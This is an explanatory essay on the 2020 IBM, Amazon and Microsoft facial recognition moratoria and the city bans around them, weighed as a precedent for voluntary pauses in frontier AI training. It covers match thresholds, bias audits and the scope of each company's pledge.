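# The 2020 facial recognition moratoria as a precedent for voluntary pauses in AI development

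## What was halted in 2020 and what an AI pause would halt

Facial recognition software compares images of faces to identify someone or confirm their identity. In June 2020, during the protests after the murder of George Floyd, three large US technology companies cut back their sales of it. IBM left the general-purpose facial recognition business, Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition service for one year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until a national law governed it. Some American cities had already banned their own agencies from using it, starting with San Francisco in 2019.

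The 2020 moratoria are one of the few cases that help show whether firms will halt a lucrative AI product when no law compels them. That question now applies to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Since 2023, the firms that build them have promised pauses, dropped some of those promises and carried out a few of the pauses. How much the 2020 case can teach about such pauses depends on what stopped, which was mostly the sale of face searches to police.

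### How a police facial search works

A search begins with a photo, called the probe image, of someone the police cannot identify. It might be a frame from a shop's security camera. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes how a machine learning model extracts the features of the face and turns them into a template, which is in effect a list of numbers. The system does the same for every photo in a database called the gallery, which for police usually contains mugshots. It then compares the probe's template with those in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score.

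The score measures only how similar two faces look. Each vendor uses its own scale, so scores from different products can't be compared directly. Some vendors, including Amazon, show scores as percentages, which are easy to misread as the probability that two photos show the same person.

What the officer sees depends on the length of the candidate list, which is the set of top matches the software returns, and on the threshold, which is the lowest score that counts as a match. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) has the clearest worked example of the threshold's effect. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that UK police use to search their national database. It searched about 180,000 reference photos with 3,513 pictures of people who were in the database and 3,914 pictures of people who were not.

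| Threshold | Searches that returned a false match for a person who was not in the database | Searches that found a person who was |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 is arguably worthwhile, since it gives seven more correct finds per hundred searches in exchange for just under three false matches per hundred. Lowering it again to 0.70 adds less than one correct find per hundred, and a third of the searches for absent people return at least one stranger. The false match rate at 0.80 was also much higher for Black women (9.9%) than for white women (0.1%).

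Better software makes it easier to choose a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports the same test on a newer product. The highest score for a wrong person was 3,051 and the lowest for a right person was 3,981, so every threshold between them gave perfect results. With the threshold set too low, at 1,860, the product returned a false match in 10% of searches for people who were not in the gallery. But the laboratory used fairly good photographs of volunteers, and detectives often have a blurred face at a bad angle. Real galleries are also bigger, and the National Academies point out that the chance of a false match grows with the size of the gallery unless the software corrects for it.

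So the error rate depends partly on where someone sets the match threshold, and police have reasons to set it low. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reported that British police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their system suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The chiefs ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the loss of leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month. Some of the lost matches must have been correct, but nobody outside the forces can say how many.

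In the United States, customers chose the match threshold. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing arm, told them that the number of misidentifications depended directly on the threshold they picked, and advised 99% where accurate matches mattered. The default was 80%, according to a 2018 Amazon statement that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced.

One early police customer strayed far from the advice. Route Fifty's *How One Law Enforcement Agency Is Using Facial Recognition to Identify Suspects* (2017) reports that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, loaded 300,000 mugshots into Amazon's cloud within days of Rekognition's launch and used a minimum similarity of 50%. Later accounts describe no minimum. The Daily Herald reported that deputies got five possible matches for every search and never saw the confidence figure. *About-Face*, by POGO, a group that monitors the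 US government, calls this arrangement an unrestricted candidate list. With no threshold, a search for a man who has never had a mugshot taken still returns five wrong matches.

The outcome then depends on the person reading the list, which is a defensible design as long as that person does the job. NIST, the US government's standards institute, distinguished between an investigational mode, in which trained examiners look through perhaps dozens of candidates, and an identification mode, which uses a high threshold and returns a very short list. In Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's face recognition tests, defended the investigational mode, arguing that a threshold near zero does no harm when staff will check the results. After the shooting at the Capital Gazette newspaper in Maryland, for example, the suspect would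 not give his name, and officials identified him by running his photo against a state database.

The US Departments of Justice and Homeland Security have since advised police to treat a candidate only as a lead, never as the sole basis for identifying someone or for probable cause, and to review the top candidates by hand before choosing one. Human review has failed to prevent some wrongful arrests. The National Academies counted at least six high-profile cases in which facial recognition played a part. All six people arrested were Black. The true number of such arrests is unknown because nobody collects full data on them.

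### Identification, verification and analysis

Police use facial identification, or one-to-many matching, to compare a photo of an unknown person (the probe image) against a database of many faces. Face verification, or one-to-one matching, checks whether two photos show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. The two share most of their underlying technology.

Facial analysis means guessing attributes such as gender, age or emotion from a face, without identifying anybody. According to the National Academies, analysis works on one image while recognition compares two, and the two use entirely different software. NIST also treats them as separate subjects and tests them in separate programmes.

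The well-known bias audits of 2018 and 2019 measured how often commercial products got a person's gender wrong, which is facial analysis, while the police were buying facial identification. The audits could not establish whether a product that misjudges the gender of dark-skinned women would also confuse one dark-skinned woman with another. The British figures for Black women show that the worry was reasonable, but a firm could truthfully answer that an audit had tested a different function from the one police used.

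A firm can also give up one of the three and keep the other two. Refusing to sell to police does not affect face checks on phones or at airport gates, a distinction that people did not always make in the public debate of 2020.

### Where a product can be stopped

An AI product passes through several stages, and a halt can come at any of them. Researchers work out methods, and engineers train a particular model on data. The company then sells the model or access to it, sometimes only to certain classes of customer, and the customers use what they bought. An earlier halt covers more, because a model that nobody trains cannot reach any buyer, but it is less precise.

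The Amazon and Microsoft measures applied at the fourth of these stages, the class of customers. Both companies refused to sell to police but could still sell to everyone else and keep improving their models. IBM acted at an earlier stage, sale itself, by leaving the business. A firm that does this stops supplying all its customers and has little reason to train new models. The city laws applied at the last stage, barring city agencies, including police, from using facial recognition software regardless of which company made it.

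A development pause halts the training or further development of a model, rather than its sale or release. A pause on frontier training would therefore come much earlier in the process than the 2020 moratoria did, which leads to four differences from 2020.

- A company that stops selling a finished model can resume the next morning. A company that stops training does not have the model, and the delay is real even if it later changes its mind.
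- Facial search was one service among a great many that Amazon sold. A frontier model is the basis for most of what its developer sells, so a pause in training puts the next version of everything at risk.
- Sales to police leave contracts, invoices and public records behind them. A training run takes place inside a company's own or rented data centres, where outsiders would have trouble confirming that it had stopped.
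- The harm that people feared from police facial recognition came about when an officer acted on a match. People who want development pauses are often worried about the model itself, whoever ends up buying it, and a rule about customers would not reassure them.

Frontier developers can also stop after training, by withholding a finished model or offering it only to chosen customers. These decisions are much more like the 2020 moratoria than a training pause is. People call all of them "pauses", which regularly causes confusion when one is cited as evidence about another.

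### Exit, company pledge, moratorium and ban

These measures can be sorted by stage, or by who can lift them and when. An exit is a firm's departure from a line of business. It has no end date and nobody can hold the firm to it, but going back means rebuilding a team and winning customers again. A company pledge is a firm's public promise to limit a product, which the firm can change and no outside body enforces. A moratorium is a halt meant to end on a set date or when a stated condition is met. A ban is a legal prohibition with no end date, binding on those the law names.

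Amazon's measure was a company pledge to observe a moratorium with an end date. Microsoft also made a pledge, but its end depended on action by Congress. According to the National Academies, several facial recognition bills had been introduced by 2024, but none had come to a vote. A moratorium that depends on someone else's action can last a very long time, and the delay also gives the firm a respectable reason to end the moratorium.

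The condition for lifting a moratorium can be technical instead of political. Stanford HAI's *Domain Shift and Emerging Questions in Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), a brief published five months after the company announcements, backed a moratorium on government and police adoption until there was a proper framework for testing systems in the settings where police would use them. This condition addresses concerns about poor performance, which better software can resolve. The National Academies separate these from concerns about what people do with software that works, such as tracking a whole population. Passing tests does not address the second kind of concern, so people who hold it will want a ban. The National Academies committee thought a ban on all facial recognition implausible as policy, though its members agreed that some uses should probably be illegal.

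Frontier AI developers have mostly made conditional commitments, usually through safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities or risks require which safeguards, and what happens if those safeguards are missing. Where the stated consequence is that training stops, the framework amounts to a company pledge that includes a conditional moratorium, and the developer itself normally judges whether the condition has been met.

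### Five questions for each case

To compare a sheriff's software subscription with a training run, one has to ask the same things of both.

1. Which activity stopped? The candidates are research, training, sale, sale to certain customers, and use. Announcements are often vague on this point.
2. What did it cost the firm? Giving up a product that earns little is weak evidence about giving up one that earns a lot. An industry survey cited by the National Academies put the whole facial recognition market at about $4 billion in 2020, which is small next to the revenue of any of the three companies.
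3. Who could enforce the halt? For a ban the answer is a court or a city council. For a company pledge it is usually nobody, though customers, employees and journalists can make breaking one embarrassing.
4. Did rivals fill the gap? Substitution is what happens when customers of a firm that stops selling move to a rival, so that use falls by less than the firm's sales. Police were well placed to switch. The mugshots were their own, and Washington County had needed only days to set up its first system.
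5. How long did it last? A halt may run to its date, end because its condition came true, or end because the firm changed its mind. Only the first two count as a promise kept.

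## Bias audits, campaigns and the first city bans, 2018 to May 2020

When the protests over George Floyd's murder began in late May 2020, Amazon had been under pressure for two years to stop selling facial recognition to police. Some critics objected to the software's mistakes on women and people with dark skin, and others objected to police having it at all. Researchers mostly gathered evidence of the mistakes, while the cities that passed bans were mostly responding to concerns about police power.

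### Four tests of accuracy

The best-known evidence of bias came from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which measured how often facial analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ got a person's gender wrong. Joy Buolamwini was at MIT, and Timnit Gebru worked for Microsoft, one of the companies tested. The standard collections of test faces were of little use because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru instead gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru split into lighter and darker halves.

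| Product (tested April and May 2017) | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The figures are error rates. There were only two possible answers, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. Two of the three products were wrong about a third of the time on darker women. A company that published only the last column could have advertised accuracy of around 90%.

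To check whether poorer photographs explained the errors on the African portraits, Buolamwini and Gebru tested the South African portraits separately. These were sharp, evenly lit and included people of every skin type. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on the men or lighter women in this group, but misclassified 23.8% of the darker women.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition firm. The three original firms had seen their results before publication, and all had released new versions within about seven months. Their error rates on darker women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not named, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker women respectively. Amazon misclassified none of the lighter men.

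Public embarrassment clearly led the firms named in the first audit to fix their products rather than stop selling them, which is roughly what one would expect when the complaint is about error rates.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested facial identification instead, as Snow (2018) describes in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. The ACLU loaded 25,000 arrest photos into Rekognition and, using the default settings, searched them with a public photo of every sitting member of the House and Senate. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition matched 28 members, including the civil rights leader John Lewis, to other people's mugshots.

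Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. The test falsely matched about one in ten members of colour and one in 25 of the other members. But only eleven members of colour were falsely matched, which alone is thin evidence of bias. The ACLU did not publish the arrest photos it used, so nobody else could repeat exactly the same test.

NIST published by far the largest study in December 2019. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were mugshots, visa photos, immigration application photos and pictures from border crossings.

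Their main result was that the rate of false positives, where the software wrongly matches photos of two different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. On the application photos, the rate was highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, though several Chinese algorithms had low rates for East Asian faces. On American mugshots, it was highest for American Indians. Women had more false positives than men, typically two to five times as many in one-to-one matching. The rate of false negatives, where the software fails to match two photos of the same person, usually varied by a factor of less than three.

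Most of these figures describe face verification. NIST tested facial identification by searching a database of 1.6 million mugshots, and *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that false positives were higher for African American women. But Grother and colleagues detected no difference between groups in some identification algorithms, including one from Idemia, and another from NEC was on many measures the most accurate they had tested.

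Both sides could therefore quote the study. The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents companies that sell this equipment, stressed that only four of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had false match rates above 1%. But NIST's false match rate applies to each single comparison, so a 1% rate would produce 3,000 false matches when one face is searched against 300,000 mugshots, the size of the gallery in Washington County, Oregon.

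Grother and colleagues also complained that people widely cited two studies of gender classification, including *Gender Shades*, as proof that face recognition was inaccurate. Their own results still supported much of the suspicion of the technology. But the algorithms they tested were prototypes, and NIST used no surveillance video or pictures from the internet. Amazon had not submitted Rekognition, so the largest study of the period provided no direct evidence about the most controversial product.

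### Amazon's reply about thresholds

Amazon responded that the ACLU had used the wrong setting, the default threshold of 80%. On the day the results came out, an Amazon spokesperson told Route Fifty that 80% was fine for photos of hot dogs and chairs, but that the company guided police to use at least 95%. The next day Matt Wood, who ran machine learning at AWS, put the figure for police at 99%. According to a timeline in the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*, Amazon and the Washington County sheriff's office had published joint instructions in June 2017 for searching arrest photos with a threshold of 85%, lower than either figure.

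Amazon was right on the narrow technical point that a higher confidence threshold reduces false matches. Wood reran the test against about 850,000 faces and claimed that false matches dropped to zero at 99%, according to the CCTV User Group, an association for camera operators. Comparitech, a technology review site, independently got a similar result in May 2020. It searched four sets of 25,000 arrest photos for American and British politicians and averaged the results. The Daily Dot reported that at 80% Rekognition wrongly matched an average of 32 members of Congress, slightly more than the ACLU had found, and that above 95% it made no false matches.

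But these tests counted only false matches, which a high enough threshold will always eliminate. Detectives also need to know how often the software would miss a person who is in the gallery, and none of these reports gave that figure for the 99% setting. One hint comes from a sheriff's office slide, found by Gizmodo, that showed a correct match with a score of 96.03%, which deputies would not have seen at a 99% threshold.

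The larger weakness in Amazon's reply was that its known police customer, the sheriff's office, used no threshold at all. Amazon had promised to suspend customers who used its services irresponsibly, but a spokesperson told Gizmodo that ignoring the 99% figure was not irresponsible. The company would not say whether it tracked the thresholds its customers chose. According to POGO, Amazon had also privately encouraged police to use lower thresholds for investigations while telling the public that police should use high ones.

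The ACLU pointed out that Amazon set the default and never asked users what they were searching for. If 99% was the only responsible setting for police, Amazon could have built it into any account it sold them.

Washington County deputies saw five faces whatever the scores, so the dispute was somewhat irrelevant there. Grother and colleagues explain that in such a setup, differences between groups in the software's false positive rates no longer matter because the result depends on the human reviewer. They cite evidence that people vary a lot in their ability to do this task and are sometimes poor at it.

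The sheriff's office was using the system heavily by then. Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies* cites records of more than 1,000 searches in a year by over 150 officers, and police credited the system with dozens of arrests. Some searches used an artist's sketch, which experts quoted by Futurism thought likely to produce more false matches. The office said in its defence that it treated results as leads and that its policy forbade investigators to act on a lead alone.

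Amazon made the threshold argument again in January 2019, this time against Raji and Buolamwini, but it was weaker here. AWS objected that they had tested gender classification when they should have tested face recognition at a 99% threshold. It said it had run the parliamentary portraits against a million other faces at that threshold, with no false matches. The two functions do differ, but a result from face recognition cannot rebut a finding about gender classification, which Amazon also sold.

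ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019), from a Washington think tank that tends to favour the technology industry, made a better version of the objection. The auditors had ignored the confidence score that the software attaches to each guess, so a guess made at 51% counted the same as one made at 99%. IBM had shown how much this could matter. Counting only guesses above 99% confidence, it reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker women, while the auditors had found 16.97%. IBM's figure is only useful alongside the share of darker women for whom the software gave no confident answer, because leaving out the hard cases can make a product look more accurate than it is.

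### The campaign against Rekognition

The campaign started in May 2018, when the ACLU released emails from police agencies that it had obtained as public records. The Willamette Week's *Amazon Sold Powerful Facial Recognition Software to the Washington County Sheriff* (2018) reported that deputies were using the software to search for suspects as many as 20 times a day. In February 2017 the sheriff's staff had warned Amazon that the ACLU might see the arrangement as the government "getting in bed with big data".

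On 18 June 2018 the ACLU and its partners delivered a petition with more than 150,000 signatures to Amazon's headquarters, along with a letter from nearly 70 organisations. The same day, nineteen investor groups wrote to Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, warning of damage to the share price. Three days later Amazon employees asked him to stop selling Rekognition to law enforcement. After the July test, five of the wrongly matched members of Congress sent him letters, and the ACLU called on Congress to impose a moratorium on police use. More than 70 AI researchers joined the campaign with an open letter in 2019.

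Amazon kept selling its facial recognition software, which it had pitched to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations, in the summer of 2018. It said publicly that government could reasonably set the confidence levels for police. Such a rule would have left Amazon free to sell to any force that complied.

Amazon argued that the investors' proposals should not be on the ballot, but shareholders voted on two of them at the annual meeting in May 2019. A proposal to stop selling Rekognition to governments, unless the board concluded that it would not contribute to violations of civil and human rights, won 2.4% of the vote. A request for an independent study of the risks won 27.5%.

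More than a quarter of the votes supported studying the problem, but almost none supported giving up the revenue. Bezos controlled about 16% of the votes, so support for a study was higher among other shareholders. Excluding his votes would still leave the other proposal with very little support. On 27 May 2020, two days after Floyd's murder, a request for a report on how customers used Amazon's surveillance products also failed, with roughly a third of the vote. Amazon changed its position two weeks later, although no shareholder majority had voted for any of these proposals.

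### Companies that had already held back

Other firms had set limits on facial recognition before 2020, though none gave up much. In December 2018 Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, wrote that the company's cloud business would not offer a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. Google had no existing business of this kind to give up, and it kept the face grouping feature in its photo app. The pledge included no deadline or test for deciding when the questions were resolved.

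Axon, the largest American supplier of police body cameras, had more at stake, because police departments were its main customers and face matching was an obvious next feature. In June 2019 the outside ethics board it had set up in 2018 concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being but continued its research, which in the terms used for AI pauses is a pause in deployment but not in development.

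In April 2019, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told an audience at Stanford that the company had turned down a California law enforcement agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over. Microsoft had judged that the software would wrongly flag women and minorities too often, because its training photos were mostly of white men. Smith did not name the agency, so this example is harder to check. He also said that Microsoft had agreed to supply an American prison, because it thought the software would work better in that more limited setting. Microsoft was deciding sale by sale, and these decisions did not commit it to refuse similar sales later.

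Smith had argued in 2018 that this was not enough, because a company that holds back loses business to one that does not. He wanted a law that would set a minimum standard for all of them. This is the substitution argument, made by a seller, and it has obvious force, but it leaves open what the law should contain.

### Washington State's 2020 law

Legislators in Washington, Microsoft's home state, considered both a moratorium and regulation. In 2019, the ACLU backed a bill that would have placed a moratorium on government use of facial recognition. Microsoft opposed a moratorium and argued for regulation, saying that a halt would also prevent valuable uses of the technology, such as finding missing people.

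Regulation won. Governor Jay Inslee signed Senate Bill 6280 on 31 March 2020, to take effect in July 2021. Its sponsor, Joe Nguyen, was a state senator who also worked for Microsoft. The law has these main requirements:

- A public agency must publish a report on a system, covering its purpose, its data and its error rates, before it starts using it.
- A trained person must review any decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as one about housing or criminal justice.
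- Vendors must let independent testers check their software for accuracy and for differences between groups.
- Police need a warrant for ongoing surveillance or real-time identification, except in emergencies.
- Police may not treat a match as the sole basis for probable cause.

These are serious requirements, and the testing rule would have applied to Amazon, whose product NIST had never examined. But the law lets sales continue, and a vendor with good software could meet every requirement, so it doesn't address the ACLU's objection to police having this power at all. Microsoft had this kind of law in mind when it later called for a national one.

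### San Francisco's ordinance

On 14 May 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 for an ordinance on surveillance technology, written by Supervisor Aaron Peskin. Most of it requires city departments to get the board's approval, under a published policy, before they acquire tools such as licence plate readers. Departments cannot seek approval for face recognition, which the ordinance bans them from using because, according to its opening findings, the danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits".

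The definition covers any automated or semi-automated process that helps identify or verify a person from their face. It excludes software that only guesses gender (the function Buolamwini and Gebru had tested) or emotion.

A department may not obtain, keep, access or use the technology or any information that came from it. Without the ban on using such information, police could have asked a neighbouring force to run their searches. A department that receives such information by accident does not break the rule if it did not ask for it and keeps a record of receiving it.

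The ordinance binds city departments, including the police. Private companies and residents can use facial recognition, and a shop owner can still hand over camera footage. The city has no power over federal agencies, so the ban does not cover their face checks at San Francisco's airport. The sheriff and the district attorney are also exempt when investigating or prosecuting, if they certify in writing that they need the technology.

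Anyone who believes a department has broken the law can sue after giving the city 30 days to fix the violation. This is the clearest difference from anything a company had offered, since nobody could sue Google for reversing its policy.

The broad definition caused problems almost immediately because city employees carried phones that unlock with the owner's face. In December 2019 the supervisors amended the ordinance so that departments could keep such phones. A company that wants to halt one use of a technology can make exceptions more quickly because it doesn't have to pass a law.

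### Other bans before June 2020

Somerville, Massachusetts, followed in June 2019 with a unanimous vote, and Oakland banned its agencies from using face recognition in July. Berkeley did the same in October, followed by Alameda in California and Brookline and Northampton in Massachusetts in December, and Cambridge in January 2020. All of these measures restrict the local government but not private use. The eight places have fewer than two million residents in total, so vendors lost very little business.

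In the summer of 2019 the ACLU repeated its Rekognition test on California's 120 state legislators. The software wrongly matched 26 of them, including Phil Ting, who was sponsoring a bill on police body cameras. The bill became law in October and barred police from using face recognition on body camera footage for three years from January 2020. It was a true moratorium, with a fixed end date and the force of law, and it covered a product that Axon had already decided not to sell.

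By then, campaigners outside the United States were also asking for a moratorium. In October 2019, Marc Rotenberg, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American research and campaign group, presented a declaration from civil society groups at a meeting of the world's data protection regulators in Tirana, Albania. Rotenberg later took part in the 2023 debate over pausing AI.

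The declaration called on governments to suspend further deployment of facial recognition for mass surveillance. During the suspension, they were to review existing systems, destroy unlawfully collected data, study bias and the risks to privacy and security, and write the legal rules and technical standards needed before any new deployment. Each government would decide for itself when it had met these conditions for ending the suspension. The declaration did not cover phone unlocking, and it covered detectives' searches of mugshots only if a government counted them as mass surveillance. It addressed its demands to countries, not to the companies that sold the software.

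## The IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announcements of June 2020

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on facial recognition between 8 and 11 June 2020, about two weeks after Floyd's murder. Each company stopped something different, for different customers and on different terms, though the announcements are often described as a single event. IBM's chief executive wrote to Congress, Amazon published a short post on its website, and Microsoft's president spoke in a live interview. Each commitment was only a few sentences long, so their scope depends heavily on the exact wording.

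### IBM, 8 June

Arvind Krishna, who had become IBM's chief executive in April, addressed his letter to five Democrats in Congress, who introduced the Justice in Policing Act, a police reform bill, the same day. Bernoff's *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reprints the letter in full. Krishna wrote mostly about police misconduct, education and job training. He made his commitment on facial recognition in one sentence, writing that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software".

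IBM had already made the decisions Krishna described. According to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, an IBM representative said the company had made them over several months and had told its customers. IBM would no longer market, sell or update the products, but it would support existing clients as needed. Quartz reported that in September 2019, eight months before Floyd's murder, IBM had quietly removed its "Detect Faces" tool from its public API, the interface through which outside developers buy access to software.

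The letter did not mention research, but IBM told The Verge that it would also stop developing and researching the technology, according to *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology* (Peters, 2020). It told Quartz much the same and said that it was not using the technology itself. IBM was therefore the only one of the three companies to say it would stop development, but it said so in comments to the press, where nobody could hold it to precise terms.

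IBM did not define "general purpose", and the phrase was narrower than some headlines suggested. The Nation Thailand's *IBM's decision to abandon facial recognition technology fueled by years of debate* (2020), a reprinted Washington Post report, cites a person familiar with IBM's thinking who said the company would keep face scans for unlocking a device. This use, known as face verification, is hard to reconcile with IBM's statement that it had stopped using the technology, unless IBM didn't count verification as facial recognition. The company also kept its object detection software, which can spot an abandoned suitcase or inspect crops.

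IBM continued to work with police. Krishna wrote that AI could help them keep citizens safe, provided that it was tested for bias and the tests were audited, and he encouraged the use of body cameras and data analytics. He called for "a national dialogue on whether and how" police should use facial recognition, not for a ban.

### Amazon, 10 June

In a 102-word post, Amazon announced "a one-year moratorium on police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology". It would still allow organisations that look for trafficked and missing people to use Rekognition, such as Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Marinus Analytics. It added that Congress seemed ready to regulate the technology and that a year might give it enough time to pass suitable rules.

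Taken literally, a moratorium on police *use* goes further than a halt to sales, because existing customers would have to stop using the service. But many people described Amazon's moratorium as a pause in sales, including Vanian (2020), in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*, and the ACLU of Northern California. Amazon did not define "police" or explain how it would enforce the rule.

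The exemptions made it even less clear which police uses Amazon had paused. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon pauses sale of facial biometrics to police*, Marinus Analytics provides police with tools for finding and shutting down human trafficking. A detective might therefore have kept some access to Rekognition through a Marinus product, and Amazon didn't say whether this was allowed.

Amazon's one-year moratorium would end in June 2021 whether or not Congress had acted or Rekognition had passed any independent test. The post did not mention Floyd, the protests, race or errors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote that Amazon had cited the protests as its reason, but the only recent event Amazon referred to was Congress's new interest in the issue.

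Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat and one of the 28 members of Congress whom Rekognition had falsely matched in the ACLU's test, found the announcement too vague to assess. Gomez (2020) wrote to Jeff Bezos on 16 June to ask whether Amazon would stop selling Rekognition to police departments during the year, whether it would stop developing it, and whether the moratorium applied to existing contracts. He also asked about federal agencies such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whether Amazon would submit the software to NIST before resuming, and what it would do if no federal law had passed when the moratorium ended.

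He attached eleven older requests that he said Amazon had ignored or answered poorly over nearly two years. One was about why Amazon sold police a product that they could run at its default threshold of 80% when the company recommended 95%.

Amazon declined to add anything to its post when ABC News asked, according to *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* (Thorbecke, 2020). It also did not respond when Quartz asked if research and development would continue. Amazon had promised only to stop police use, which suggests that this work would continue.

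### Microsoft, 11 June

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made his announcement in an interview with the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius. *Under Pressure, Microsoft Steps Further From Facial Recognition for Police* (Bekker, 2020) includes the longest transcript. Smith said that Microsoft did not sell facial recognition to US police departments "today", because of principles it had already adopted. He promised that it would not do so "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights".

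Microsoft's pledge stopped no sales, because the company had no US police departments as customers for its facial recognition product and was only promising not to acquire any. Even the EFF, which followed the subject closely, had called Microsoft one of the largest vendors of face surveillance to police, and later had to publish a correction.

Microsoft's pause had no end date. Smith pledged that it would last until a national law existed. People sometimes mistakenly say that Microsoft, like Amazon, paused for one year, because the announcements came a day apart and news summaries ran them together. *Tech Giants Face Off With Police*, an item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described Amazon's one-year moratorium and then "a similar hiatus" at Microsoft. Smart Cities Dive correctly reported one year for Amazon and an indefinite halt for Microsoft. Amazon extended its moratorium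 indefinitely in May 2021, as the ACLU (2021) reported.

Smith's condition was also loose, because he did not say what a law "grounded in human rights" would have to contain. Microsoft would judge for itself whether Congress had passed one. The law had to be national, so Washington State's 2020 law would not release the company from its promise even in its home state. But a week later Smith said that the Washington law, which let sales to police continue, could serve as a model for the federal government.

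He also promised "additional review factors" for other uses of the technology. Microsoft already had an internal committee that decided when to sell facial recognition to particular customers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police*, the company would not disclose the committee's criteria, though it gave a few examples of contracts it had turned down, so outsiders would have had trouble telling whether the new factors changed anything.

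| | IBM, 8 June | Amazon, 10 June | Microsoft, 11 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Sale, development and research of "general purpose" facial recognition and analysis | Police use of Rekognition | Nothing at once; it promised not to start selling |
| For whom | All customers, with support for existing ones | "Police", undefined | US police departments |
| Until when | No end date | One year | No end date |
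| Condition for resuming | None given | None; Amazon hoped for rules from Congress | A national law "grounded in human rights" |
| What continued | Face scans to unlock devices, object detection | Use by other customers, including groups looking for trafficked and missing people | Sales to everyone else |

### Federal agencies

Smith had spoken only of "police departments in the United States", and Biometric Update's *Microsoft joins the crowd in declining to sell facial biometrics* noted that this wording seemed to allow sales to federal agencies. On 17 June, the ACLU released emails, obtained by suing the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which showed that Microsoft had tried to sell that federal agency its facial recognition software between September 2017 and December 2018. The DEA had piloted the software but had not bought it by November 2018, because of criticism of the FBI's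 use of similar technology.

The next day an interviewer at Politico asked Smith for a firm answer about federal law enforcement. According to FedScoop's *Microsoft president won't commit to moratorium on sale of facial recognition*, he did not give one. He said that no federal law enforcement agency was buying the product at the time and that Microsoft would not allow uses that put people's fundamental rights at risk. He added that much of the federal government did work other than law enforcement.

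This argument has some merit, since a vendor might reasonably treat a passport check at an airport differently from a drug investigation. But Smith could have allowed airport use and still ruled out the DEA, the FBI and ICE by name. He chose not to, a week after saying publicly that facial recognition was too sensitive to sell to a small-town police department without a national law.

Amazon also left open whether its moratorium covered agencies such as ICE. This mattered more in Amazon's case because it had pitched its software to ICE in 2018. ICE agents make arrests, so they might count as police, and Gomez was right to ask. According to an NPR report quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition*, the police reform bill then before Congress would have limited federal officers' use of facial recognition.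 Amazon was therefore waiting for Congress while the main bill dealt with agencies that its moratorium might not have covered.

IBM's exit had no such gap, because it applied to every customer.

### Why the companies acted

Krishna and Smith presented their decisions as matters of principle. Krishna quoted a 1953 letter from IBM's president on equal opportunity in hiring, and Smith said Microsoft had taken "a principled stand" for two years. A person familiar with IBM's decision told the Washington Post that it followed more than two years of criticism from human rights and privacy advocates. Global Voices (2020) gave a more ambivalent account, in which the protests drove IBM to honour its own ethical charter.

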